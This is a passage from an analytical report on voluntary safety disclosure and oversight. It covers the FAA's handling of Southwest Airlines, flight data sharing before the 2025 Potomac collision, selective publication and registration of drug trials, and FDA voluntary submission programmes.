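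Two FAA inspectors who worked under the supervisor objected. On 22 March, at Chicago's Midway airport, one of them saw a mechanic repairing a crack in an aircraft, which the inspector believed was one Southwest had listed in its disclosure. The aircraft had flown the day before, and a colleague told him that their supervisor had given permission. After one of the two inspectors raised his concerns within the FAA, somebody made an anonymous complaint against him, and the agency took him off oversight work for five months while it investigated. Nobody substantiated the complaint. According to the office manager, the supervisor had indicated that it came from a Southwest representative.

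An internal FAA review found in April 2007 that the supervisor had condoned flights by aircraft known to be unairworthy. The agency transferred him to another office but took no enforcement action against Southwest until November. By April 2008, when Scovel testified before a congressional committee about the case, the FAA had proposed a fine of more than $10 million.

Southwest's disclosure did not meet at least two of the programme's conditions. The airline had not stopped the violation, and its fix was to counsel the staff responsible and add one employee. The supervisor accepted this, and Southwest reported after its own follow-up audit that the fix had worked. But between December 2006 and March 2008 the airline violated four directives eight times, including five times in 2008. Southwest found the last case, one more aircraft that had missed the same fuselage inspection, only because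 Scovel's office asked it to recheck its figures. The FAA could have checked for itself, but it did not obtain the registration numbers of the disclosed aircraft until eight months after the disclosure.

### A regulator too close to the airline

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA’s Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) doesn't use the term but describes something close to it, an "overly collaborative relationship" between the FAA's local office and Southwest. One FAA supervisor could both accept a disclosure and close it without a manager's approval. Southwest's disclosure programme was run by a former FAA inspector who had reported to that supervisor and had joined the airline within two weeks of leaving the FAA. The report also criticises a 2003 customer service initiative in which the FAA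 defined its customers as the people and companies that asked it for certificates and other services, which meant mainly the aviation industry and not passengers.

The office manager had already complained in 2005 that the supervisor let Southwest submit a violation as a voluntary disclosure even though an FAA inspector had found it. An internal review found the disclosure questionable but saw no wider problem. Another review found that the supervisor had sent Southwest five letters of concern, which require no corrective action, in cases that called for enforcement.

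The supervisor himself gave a different motive. He admitted to FAA investigators that he should have grounded the aircraft, but said he felt that doing so "would have negative consequences for the FAA". He may have been thinking of the inspections his office had missed. FAA inspectors should have examined Southwest's system for complying with directives every five years, but had not done so since 1999. It was one of 21 important inspections that the office had not carried out for at least five years, and a mass grounding would have drawn attention to them. If that was his reason, he was protecting his own agency more than the airline. A disclosure can embarrass the regulator as well as the firm, because people will ask why the regulator had not found the problem.

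The FAA defends disclosure programmes by arguing that they reveal problems it might not otherwise learn about. It also argues that fines are only a way to get airlines to obey the rules, and that airlines that expect leniency for honest reports will invest more in checking themselves. The Southwest case gives this some support, since the airline itself found and reported the missed inspections. But if the FAA had kept up its own inspections, it might have found the weakness in Southwest's system years earlier.

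Scovel supported disclosure programmes in principle and did not want the FAA to go back to relying mainly on fines. But he objected that the agency depended on the programmes too heavily and risked giving repeat violators an easy amnesty. His objection seems right. At Southwest, the FAA neither inspected the airline's system nor checked what the airline disclosed, so the programme replaced oversight when it should have added to it.

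### What the FAA changed

The inspector general made eight recommendations, and the FAA fully accepted six. From May 2008, a manager at the FAA office had to approve each disclosure and confirm that the fix was complete before the office closed the case. A senior official at the airline also had to sign. The FAA agreed to examine repeat violations more closely. It also began work on a rule that would bar its former inspectors for two years from dealing with the agency on behalf of an airline they had inspected.

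The FAA refused to rotate supervisory inspectors between offices. It said that moving families regularly was impractical and that rotating the principal inspectors alone would cost $12 million a year. It also declined to set up an independent body to investigate safety concerns raised by its own staff, and offered an internal reporting system instead. The DOT Office of Inspector General called that response unacceptable because the new system added another step to an internal process that had already failed.

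In 2012, Congress tightened the disclosure programme by requiring the FAA to confirm that no inspector has already discovered a violation with the same root causes and that the airline has not already disclosed one. The 2024 circular still lets the FAA decide case by case whether to accept the disclosure of a repeat violation.

According to AVweb's *DOT*, a later audit by the inspector general criticised the FAA for accepting Southwest's argument that certain problems posed little risk. One involved 88 aircraft bought from various countries, some of which flew for long periods without meeting the rules. An internal FAA investigation then found mismanagement and a lack of oversight at the FAA's Southwest office, despite years of changes in its managers and staff. This suggests that the 2007 failure had causes beyond one bad supervisor.

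### Flight data and who may see it

An airline can disclose only the violations it notices. Flight data monitoring, which the FAA calls Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), can reveal events that nobody has reported. The airline routinely analyses data recorded on its aircraft for signs of danger, such as approaches that are too fast or too steep. Because the recorder runs whether or not the crew thinks anything went wrong, the data can also show how often such events actually happen, which voluntary reports cannot.

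Pilots saw that the same recordings could be used to punish them. In the late 1990s, AVweb reported that pilots' organisations would refuse to cooperate if the FAA could use the data for enforcement. FAA lawyers doubted that the agency could legally ignore evidence that an aircraft was unfit to fly or a pilot unqualified.

In its *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the FAA issued a regulation, 14 CFR 13.401, under which it will not use data from an approved monitoring programme in enforcement against the airline or its employees, except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts. According to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance*, monitoring flight data is voluntary and an airline can do it without the FAA's approval, but it needs approval to get this protection. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Information* (2003) added protection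 under Part 193, which limits whom the FAA can show the data to.

Since 2007 the FAA and the industry have pooled flight data, voluntary reports and radar records in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system (ASIAS). The MITRE Corporation, a contractor, removes identifying details from the confidential data, combines it, and gives participants the results. By 2013 the system held voluntary data covering 95 percent of operations under the rules for large airlines (AIN, 2019). By 2024 it had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines, and digital data from more than 32 million flights.

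The FAA's system for analyzing and sharing airline safety data is meant to identify and address risks before they lead to accidents, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013). Yet The Washington Times (2013) reported that the FAA did not let its inspectors see the confidential airline data. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that inspectors still had no access to national trends that could have improved their work. HSToday reported that the FAA did not expect the system to have its full predictive capabilities until 2025.

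The data is secret because airlines might stop contributing if inspectors could look up their records. But the secrecy means inspectors can't use the country's largest collection of safety data to decide which airline to inspect more closely.

### The warnings before the Potomac collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet approaching runway 33 at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was on Route 4, a charted helicopter route that ran along the river and crossed the approach to the runway. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet over the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft. The helicopter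 in the collision was flying above that maximum.

In the weeks after the accident, ASIAS gave the NTSB a count of how often commercial aircraft and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport. Between October 2021 and December 2024, they came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

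This count came from radar, not from disclosures by airlines or pilots. It doesn't show how many of the encounters were dangerous, since the pilots may have seen each other and kept apart. Voluntary sources held far fewer cases, but each was one that a pilot or controller had thought worth reporting.

| Source | Who supplied it | Period | Encounters between aircraft and helicopters near the airport |
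|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP reports | Airline pilots, voluntarily | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' action programme | Controllers, voluntarily | Jan 2011 – Aug 2023 | 26 |
| ASRS reports | Pilots, controllers and others, voluntarily | 1988 – 2024 | 33 |
| Mandatory occurrence reports | Controllers, by requirement | Mar 2013 – Mar 2024 | 90 |
| Flight data monitoring | Airlines, voluntarily | 2021 – 2024 | 5,328 traffic alerts and 78 commands to climb or descend |
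| Radar | FAA | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 15,214 |

Both kinds of alert in the flight data come from the airliner's collision-avoidance system, which first warns the crew about nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, issues a command to climb or descend. The airport had 13.9 such commands per 10,000 flights from all causes, below the national average of 21.7, and ranked 114th of 257 airports. But the system does not issue these commands to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, so they could not reveal a conflict at the height of Route 4. The traffic warnings do occur at lower altitudes, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport were not set up to record them.

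This partly explains why PSA did not identify a heightened risk of collision with helicopters. The airline reviewed its pilots' reports and the alerts available through ASIAS, but it had no access to the radar counts. Its data also took three to six months to appear in ASIAS. The Army did not take part in ASIAS. Its records contained no near misses around the airport, and it did not monitor flight data from its helicopters for safety.

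The FAA had much less excuse, because its air traffic organisation, which runs the control towers, had access to the radar data, the controllers' reports and ASRS, and limited access to the airline data. Between June 2022 and May 2025, an automated tool flagged 874 encounters around the airport for review, and FAA staff classified none of them as a near collision. The NTSB found that the staff had concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule. The FAA's own orders also required annual reviews of the helicopter routes, but it could not produce records of them.

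Some FAA controllers did recognise the danger. The Air Current describes a near miss on 24 May 2013, when a regional jet broke off its landing at the same place to avoid a helicopter. Controllers at the airport formed a working group that year and proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government, but the NTSB found no record of the proposal or any reply. The group later asked the FAA to mark three collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots referred to ground movements and were not part of the specification for that kind of chart.

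The NTSB concluded that limited access to data had made it harder for industry and government to identify the hazard. That is persuasive for the airline and the Army, but it explains little about the FAA, because controllers had already told the agency where the danger was and suggested a remedy. More data would not have made their proposal much clearer. No one had a duty to answer them. An airline that wants the FAA to accept its disclosure has to propose a fix and show that it works, but the FAA's air traffic organisation had no such obligation when its own staff reported a hazard. The FAA removed that stretch of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025, six weeks after the collision.

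Better data would still have helped in some ways. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that the early and later counts of close encounters conflicted and that there was no standard definition of a close encounter. Helicopter operators were largely unaware they had been setting off alerts in airliners, and one changed its procedures after finding out. The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter, promptly notify everyone involved in one, and publish a database of them. The FAA could build much of that database from its own radar records without breaking any promise of confidentiality to the airlines.

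## Drug trial results before and after the law required them

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) saw the trials behind a drug's approval, but doctors and patients saw only what the manufacturer and the medical journals chose to publish. The FDA was better informed than the FAA, which held airline data that its own inspectors could not see.

The duty to tell the FDA was strict. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, explain that a company had to register with the agency every trial it meant to use in support of an application to sell a drug or change its label. It had to specify its methods in advance, then submit the results with the raw data, which FDA statisticians analysed again. (The agency also invites some kinds of safety data without requiring them.)

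Before 2007, drug firms could mostly choose whether to tell the public about their trials. A 1997 law required them to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions, according to HealthDay, and the government opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Registering other trials was voluntary, and so was publishing the results of any trial. Congress changed this with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA) of 2007, but a lawsuit and a group of journal editors had already changed firms' practices.

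### Paroxetine in children

GlaxoSmithKline sold the antidepressant paroxetine as Paxil in the United States and Seroxat in Britain. The FDA approved it for adults in 1992, and many US doctors also prescribed it to children, which was legal. During the 1990s a predecessor of the company began several trials in children and adolescents with depression. A 2001 journal article on one of them, Study 329, described paroxetine as effective and generally well tolerated in adolescents, although the drug had not beaten a placebo on either of the trial's two main outcomes. Two more trials also failed to show that it worked, and the company had published neither by the time its conduct came to court. An internal document from 1998 stated the aim of managing the release of the data to limit commercial damage.

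In June 2004 Eliot Spitzer, then attorney general of New York, sued GlaxoSmithKline for fraud. No law required the company to publish the trials, so Spitzer argued that it had deceived doctors by promoting the favourable study and hiding the others. In August the company settled for $2.5 million. It admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to post summaries of its trials on a public website.

The money was trivial for a company of that size. The legal argument was more important, because it turned a law against deception into something close to a duty to disclose. But it relied on the company having advertised one trial while staying silent about two others. Spitzer would have found it much harder to accuse a company of misleading anyone if it had published nothing about children.

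The case also exposed a gap in British law, which did not clearly oblige a company to report safety findings from trials outside a drug's licensed uses. Officials spent more than four years investigating whether GlaxoSmithKline should have told them sooner that its trials showed more suicidal behaviour among young people taking the drug. In 2008 they decided not to prosecute because of that gap. In the United States, FDA staff pooled paediatric trials of nine antidepressants and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4 percent of young patients on the drugs and 2 percent of those on a placebo. Doctors could not have made this comparison from journals, because some of the trials were unpublished. The agency ordered its strongest type of warning in October 2004.

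*Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* describes a request to the FDA, under the Freedom of Information Act, for its reviews of six widely prescribed antidepressants. The FDA had received information on all the trials, but the copies it released left out the average change in patients' symptoms for nine trials in which the drug had not clearly worked better than the placebo. The researchers found the figures for four of those trials on GlaxoSmithKline's new online register.

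### How the journals' record differed from the FDA's

Turner and colleagues took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004 and looked for a journal article on each trial. If they found none, they asked the manufacturer. They then compared the main result in each article with the FDA's judgement of whether the trial had succeeded on the outcome the company had named in advance. They counted a trial as questionable if it missed that outcome but did well on several secondary ones.

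| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published, agreeing with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Companies and their investigators left 31 percent of the 74 trials in the FDA's files unpublished. The published articles reported positive results for 48 of 51 trials, or 94 percent. According to the FDA's files, 38 of all 74 trials were positive, or 51 percent.

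The published articles also made the drugs look more effective. Turner and colleagues expressed each drug's benefit as an effect size, the difference in average score between patients on the drug and patients on the placebo, divided by the spread of scores. The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the articles, about a third higher. The drugs still worked better than the placebo on average, but the missing trials led doctors to expect too much of them.

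Eleven of the articles presented a favourable result as the trial's main outcome when the drug had failed on the actual main outcome. Nine of them left out the failed outcome altogether. An outsider without the original plan could not have noticed the switch.

These figures cannot show who was at fault, since companies may not have submitted the articles or journals may have rejected them, as the paper acknowledges. The figures measure whether the drugs worked, so they are only indirect evidence of how companies treated findings of harm.

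According to Medical News Today, some manufacturers replied that they posted results on their websites or in public registries. Kay Dickersin, who directed the Center for Clinical Trials at Johns Hopkins, answered that many studies were in neither place and that the average person did not know the main registry was incomplete. Her second point is more damaging, because a doctor in 2000 had no list of the trials companies had begun and so could not tell which results were missing.

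### Journals that refused unregistered trials

In September 2004, two weeks after the paroxetine settlement, the editors of 11 leading journals, writing as the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, announced a new rule in *Clinical Trial Registration*. They would consider a trial for publication only if the investigators had entered it in a free public registry before enrolling the first patient. The rule covered trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005. Investigators had until 13 September 2005 to register older trials.

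The rule worked because companies had to register a trial before they knew its result. A company that already has a disappointing result loses little if a journal refuses to print it. Before the trial starts, however, the company wants to keep the option of publishing a good result, since an article in a leading journal helps persuade doctors to prescribe the drug. To keep that option it has to register the trial, and it can't later pretend that the trial never took place. The registry entry also records the main outcome, so others can catch the kind of switch that Turner and colleagues found.

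Zarin and colleagues, who ran ClinicalTrials.gov, counted its entries before and after the September deadline. HealthDay reported that the number rose 73 percent between 20 May and 11 October 2005, from 13,153 to 22,714. Ganguli writes in *A Question of Quality* that the rush before the deadline was sharpest among universities. This fits with academics needing publications as much as companies do.

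There were other pressures to register trials in the same months. In *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies*, Zarin says that the public understood the need for registries only after the outcry over Paxil and over Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. But Zarin dates the surge in registrations to the editors' announcement. Evidence from Japan also suggests that the announcement prompted the surge. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* found a peak around September 2005 in a Japanese registry, where American lawsuits are a less likely cause. Registrations there then fell and stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years, so part of the surge was a backlog of older trials.

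Some companies complied in form only. In *Update on Trials Registration* (2005), the journal editors De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues complained that certain firms had entered "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name, which US law already required. This made it impossible to search for a drug's trials by name. The editors adopted a list of 20 items drawn up at a World Health Organization meeting and warned that they would treat an entry with empty or uninformative fields as inadequate. Journals can enforce such a standard with little effort because the firm comes to them wanting to publish a manuscript.

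The journals had little power over trials published elsewhere or not published at all. *Trial Registration Numbers Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications* examined trial reports published in November 2010. In journals that belonged to the committee, 38 of 39 reports gave a registration number. In other journals that said they followed the committee's rules, only 95 of 190 did, though some of the remaining trials had been registered without the report mentioning it. An author could send a report of an unregistered trial to a less strict journal, and no editor could make a firm publish results it preferred to withhold.

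### Did registration change the results?

If firms and researchers had been choosing their outcomes after seeing the data, fewer trials should have succeeded once registration made them choose beforehand. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked for this drop in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They found a significant benefit on the main outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57 percent) and 2 of the 25 published later (8 percent).

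Registration probably accounts for only part of the fall. A trial of a drug that does nothing might measure five unrelated outcomes, each with a one in twenty chance of looking favourable by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. To reach 57 percent by luck alone, researchers would have to measure sixteen or seventeen such outcomes in every trial, so some of the earlier drugs must have worked.

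Factors other than registration could plausibly explain the drop in reported benefits. Patients in later trials often already took statins and effective blood pressure drugs, which left less room for a new treatment to help. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out changes in placebo use, which stayed constant, and industry co-sponsorship, which did not make trials more likely to report a benefit. But no trial published before 2000 could have been on a registry that opened that year, so the data can hardly separate the effect of registration from other changes in heart medicine at about the same time.

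A later study of antidepressants avoids part of this problem by comparing each article with the FDA's verdict on the same trial. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the earlier analysis on 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 trials that were not positive (47 percent, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs). The articles overstated the effect size by 0.05, half the 0.10 found for the older drugs.

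The improvement was uneven, and its pattern suggests that registration played a part in it. The paper lists seven trials of vilazodone. The two that succeeded have registry numbers and published articles, and the five that failed have neither. A doctor reading the journals would have seen only the two successes, while the FDA had seen all seven trials. By contrast, every trial of the two most recently approved drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, is listed with a registry number and was published in a journal, including the five that failed. Four drugs are too few to settle whether registration contributed, and firms may have become more willing to register and to publish for the same reasons.

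### What the 2007 law requires

FDAAA went further than the journals by requiring results as well as registration. Whoever is responsible for a covered trial, usually its sponsor, must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and submit summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date (*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*). That date is roughly when investigators collect the last measurement of the main outcome.

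The law took a long time to have much effect. The government did not issue the detailed rule until 2016, and it came into force on 18 January 2017, so the first results under it were due in early 2018. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that most of the more than 500,000 studies on the site fall outside the legal requirements, including observational studies, small feasibility studies of medical devices, and phase 1 drug trials. Exempting phase 1 trials is odd from a safety standpoint, because they are the first tests of a drug in people and a main purpose of them is to find out whether it is toxic.

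DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41 percent of the trials, and either on time or late for 64 percent. The rates had changed little by 2021, when DeVito told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, that about 70 percent of trials covered by the law eventually reported results and fewer than 40 percent met the deadline.

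The most recent official figure is similar. In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to be subject to the reporting requirement and past their deadline had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. On 30 March it had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the agency did not disclose what period it had examined. The figure also does not show how many of the other 70 percent reported late, so it is weak evidence of any improvement since 2019.

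A legal duty seems to make a large difference. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined 811 completed trials of one family of diabetes drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 110 of the 124 trials the law covered, or 88 percent, and for 177 of the 687 it did not, or 26 percent. The two groups differ in other ways, since covered trials must have a connection to the United States and industry-funded trials in the sample reported more often than others. But the mix of sponsors does not easily explain so wide a gap.

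Europe has done no better than America. Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, cites an academic study that found that half of all medicine trials in Europe broke a new transparency law. After 20 health groups complained in June 2026, the European regulator announced measures to improve reporting.

### Eight notices and no fines

The FDA enforces the US law in steps. It first sends a pre-notice asking the sponsor to correct the problem. If that fails, it can send a formal notice of noncompliance, and a sponsor that does not act within 30 days of the notice may face a fine. *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) gives the maximum as $10,000 a day.

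FDA has rarely gone beyond the first step, a pre-notice. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the agency had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight notices since 2021. In July 2026, the fines column in the table of notices on FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page was empty. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent further noncompliance letters in October to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex.

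The FDA has sent about 18 pre-notices a year, and some 3,000 trials appear to be overdue. If it chose among them at random, a sponsor withholding an embarrassing result would have about a 0.6 percent chance of receiving a pre-notice for that trial in any year. The sponsor could still avoid a fine by filing the results then or within 30 days of the formal notice that followed, so in practice only sponsors that ignore both letters risk being fined.

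The FDA's letters about overdue trial results work, but it sends few of them. Its first formal notice went to Acceleron Pharma in April 2021, after the company had not responded to earlier messages. Within a day, Acceleron filed the results of the study, which were negative. UAEM, a campaign group that wants more enforcement, also concludes that the notices have been highly successful in getting results submitted. The small number of notices is hard to defend, since a letter takes the agency little effort. Researchers at Oxford have been doing part of the FDA's job by building a public tracker of overdue trials. The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* explains that they built it because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance itself.

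Observers disagree about why sponsors fail to report. Marty Makary, who was FDA commissioner when the reminders went out, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who advise such companies, think that deliberate concealment is uncommon and blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. They have an interest in saying so, but the evidence mostly supports them. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found that industry sponsors complied more often than universities and hospitals, and that sponsors with many trials complied far more often than those with few. Large drug companies have more to hide than university clinics, but they also have departments that file the forms. The eight notices went to two individual doctors, a foundation and five companies, none of them among the largest in the industry.

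Carelessness and concealment can still overlap, because sponsors tend to delay writing up studies that failed. If they fail to report mainly because they are disorganised, reminders should help a great deal. Reminders would have less effect on the few sponsors that have a reason to withhold their results, which are the results that matter most.

Sponsors do better when the FDA asks for a particular study. The agency often approves a drug on condition that the company does further research, or accepts the company's commitment to do it. In July 2026, RAPS reported on an analysis of such drugs, which found that companies had completed the studies for nearly nine in ten of them and had published the vast majority of the results. In these cases, both the company and the agency know which study is due and who is responsible for it.

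### Trade secrets, privacy and misreading

Bhatt (2008) recalls in *Registration of clinical trials* that companies and many researchers at first opposed registration because they feared it would be burdensome and stifle competition. The industry preferred its own system. In the same week as the editors' statement, BioCentury's *Journals to require trial registration* (2004) reported that the US drug manufacturers' association would launch its own database of trials on 1 October.

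The journal editors had expected the argument that disclosure would help competitors, and replied that greater public confidence in research would make up for the costs. This is not a very good answer, because the whole industry shares the gain in confidence, while a single firm bears the loss when a rival reads its plans. A better answer is that a rule for every firm also lets each one see what its rivals are doing. The rules also allowed some secrecy. The journals exempted phase 1 trials and let editors decide case by case about small exploratory ones, and the law lets a company apply to delay its results while it seeks approval for a drug.

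Companies also warn that disclosure could compromise the privacy of patients who took part. This is a weak objection to publishing the results that FDAAA requires, which are tables of totals and averages, but a serious one to releasing individual patients' records, since someone's age, hospital and rare disease may be enough to identify them. The usual remedy is to remove identifying details and let approved researchers analyse the records on a secure system that prevents copying.

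The last objection is that outsiders will misread raw data. Someone who runs enough comparisons on a large trial will find an alarming difference by chance, and patients may stop taking a useful drug because of it. Independent researchers can reduce this risk by publishing their analysis plan first, as companies are supposed to do. The people who ran a trial are also not always the most reliable interpreters of its data. In *Restoring Study 329* (2015), Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the paroxetine trial that GlaxoSmithKline had published fourteen years earlier, using patient records that the company let them consult through a secure system. They followed the original plan and found that the drug had worked no better than the placebo and had caused more harm, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The original investigators rejected those conclusions, but by then other researchers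 could apply for the data and check.

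## Three FDA programmes that invite safety data

Drug companies had to show the FDA trials that they could hide from doctors, but in other areas the agency has had to ask for safety data. It has invited drug companies to share early genetic research, developers of genetically engineered crops to discuss new foods before selling them, and food companies to explain why they consider an ingredient safe. In all three programmes companies send test results, or a summary of them, and the FDA runs no tests of its own. Crop developers nearly always take part. Some drug companies did, while food companies have probably kept more ingredients from the FDA than they have disclosed.

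### Genetic data that would not count against a drug

Pharmacogenomics is the use of genetic tests alongside drug treatment, for example to identify patients who need a lower dose or face a higher risk of side effects. In *Pharmacogenomic Data Submissions* (2005), FDA acknowledged that drug companies were reluctant to do this testing during the stages of development it regulates, because they did not know how the agency would use the results. Its rules on what companies must submit were written before such tests were common and did not mention them.

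Suppose a company gives a new drug to rats and measures the activity of thousands of genes in their livers. The livers look healthy, but some genes linked to stress are unusually active, and nobody knows whether that matters. A cautious FDA reviewer might ask for another animal study, which could delay the drug by months. The company could have avoided the delay by not measuring the genes. Polinsky and Shavell described this problem, in which a duty to disclose discourages testing.

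The FDA gave up little when it promised not to act on exploratory results, because it already had good reasons not to base decisions on them. Laboratories had not validated many of the methods, results could vary with the equipment, and a finding in one species or group of patients often did not apply to another. *Workgroup Report*, which gives the views of an FDA subcommittee, describes some exploratory gene studies that companies had included in ordinary drug applications. The companies submitted these studies on paper, and most listed only some of the affected genes. Some studies had used too few animals or had mixed tissue from several animals.

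Under the 2005 guidance, companies could choose whether to submit exploratory genetic results. A company had to submit results if it used them to make decisions about a particular trial or animal safety study, such as which patients to admit, or if it wanted to mention them on the drug's label. Separate rules covered tests whose meaning scientists already accepted, such as those for genes that affect how the body breaks down certain drugs. The range of voluntary results was bound to change, because a result that nobody could interpret in 2005 might be well understood ten years later, and companies would then have to submit it.

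The FDA (2005) promised not to use voluntary data for regulatory decisions. It also sent the data to a new Interdisciplinary Pharmacogenomics Review Group, to keep the data from influencing the staff who reviewed the company's required submissions. The promise resembles the FAA's ban on using pilots' reports for enforcement, and the review group's purpose was similar to that of NASA's role in the pilots' reporting system.

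But the separation was much weaker than NASA's. According to FDA's *Interdisciplinary Pharmacogenomics Review Group (IPRG)*, the group's members came from several parts of the agency, including the centres that approve drugs. When reviewers asked, the group also advised them on genetic data in required submissions. A scientist who had seen a worrying voluntary result could therefore advise on an application from the same company, and would still know about the result even if the FDA kept it out of its written reasons. Removing names, as NASA does, would have made no sense because companies wanted to discuss their own drugs.

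BIO, a biotechnology trade association, raised concerns about the group when the FDA proposed it. BIO also asked for clearer definitions of which genetic tests counted as valid. A test's validity helped determine what a company had to submit.

In return for the data, the FDA offered early, informal meetings with its genetics experts. These were useful to companies planning to rely on genetic tests later, because they could learn how the agency would interpret the tests while they could still change their research.

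*Current and Future Applications of Toxicogenomics*, a survey about the study of how drugs and other chemicals change gene activity, found that only about 20 percent of responding pharmaceutical organisations had taken part in a voluntary submission. Nearly half of respondents from regulated industries said they would consider it. The share among all drug companies may have been lower, because people who answer such a survey probably work in the field.

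After nearly two years, the FDA drew on the submissions it had received to write a paper expanding its advice on genetic data, as BioPharm International's *FDA Releases Concept Paper Pharmacogenomics* reported. It also set up a joint version of the scheme with the European Medicines Agency. *The FDA’s Experience with Emerging Genomics Technologies* says the agency later widened the scheme to other kinds of large-scale molecular data and renamed it. More recently, the FDA issued draft guidance to replace the 2005 document, according to *The emergence, implementation, and future growth of pharmacogenomics in psychiatry*.

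The scheme suited a period when the FDA needed to learn how to interpret a new kind of evidence. Because the FDA had promised not to base decisions on what it received, it had to rely on its ordinary reporting rules to stop a dangerous drug.

### Consultations on engineered crops

In 1992 the FDA announced that it would regulate foods from genetically engineered crops much as it regulated other foods. Developers were responsible for the safety of their foods. They needed the FDA's approval only if the engineering added something that legally counted as a food additive, such as a protein very different from the proteins people already eat. The FDA encouraged developers to consult it before selling a new crop, but did not require them to.

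A consultation usually starts while the developer is still working on the plant, with a discussion of the safety questions it raises. The developer then does the tests and sends the FDA a summary. The summary describes which genes were added, where they came from and what they do. It also covers whether any new protein could be toxic or cause allergies, and compares the food's nutrients and natural toxins with those of the conventional crop. FDA scientists read the summary and may ask for more information. When they are satisfied, the agency writes to the developer to say that it has no further questions, and publishes the letter.

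The letter is not an approval. Ronholm and Hansen, of the consumer group Consumer Reports, argue in *A Regulatory Mirage* (2026) that the FDA only acknowledges the company's own conclusion in these consultations and does not independently verify safety. They want a compulsory safety assessment before sale, which they say international food standards call for. They are right about the letter's legal meaning, but a developer still has to answer the scientists' questions to get the letter.

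In January 2001 the FDA proposed requiring developers to notify it at least 120 days before selling a genetically engineered food. The agency said that, to its knowledge, every developer with such a food on the US market had already consulted it. It never finalized the proposal, and consultation is still voluntary. High participation weakened the case for a rule, which would have changed little for developers who were already consulting.

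Developers have strong commercial reasons to consult. Grain from many farms is mixed in storage and on ships, so an engineered variety that one important customer rejects can spoil the sale of a whole cargo. The European Union, Japan and China all require their own approvals for engineered crops. The Swiss company Syngenta sold an engineered maize to American farmers before China had approved it, and in late 2013 China began rejecting American shipments that contained it. Farmers and grain companies sued Syngenta over their losses, and it later agreed to pay about $1.5 billion. Syngenta had completed its FDA consultation, so the case does not show what skipping one would cost, but it does show how much a developer can lose by selling a crop without a clearance that US law does not require.

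In 2024, the FDA issued guidance that expanded its invitation to cover gene-edited plants. Gene editing can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species, and some of these changes could also arise through ordinary breeding. A developer can go through a full consultation or, if the plant raises fewer safety questions, ask for a simpler voluntary meeting before sale.

### Ingredients the FDA has never heard of

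Since 1958, US law has required companies to get FDA approval before using a food additive. The law exempts substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS) for their intended use. A company can decide for itself that an ingredient is GRAS and put it in food without telling the FDA.

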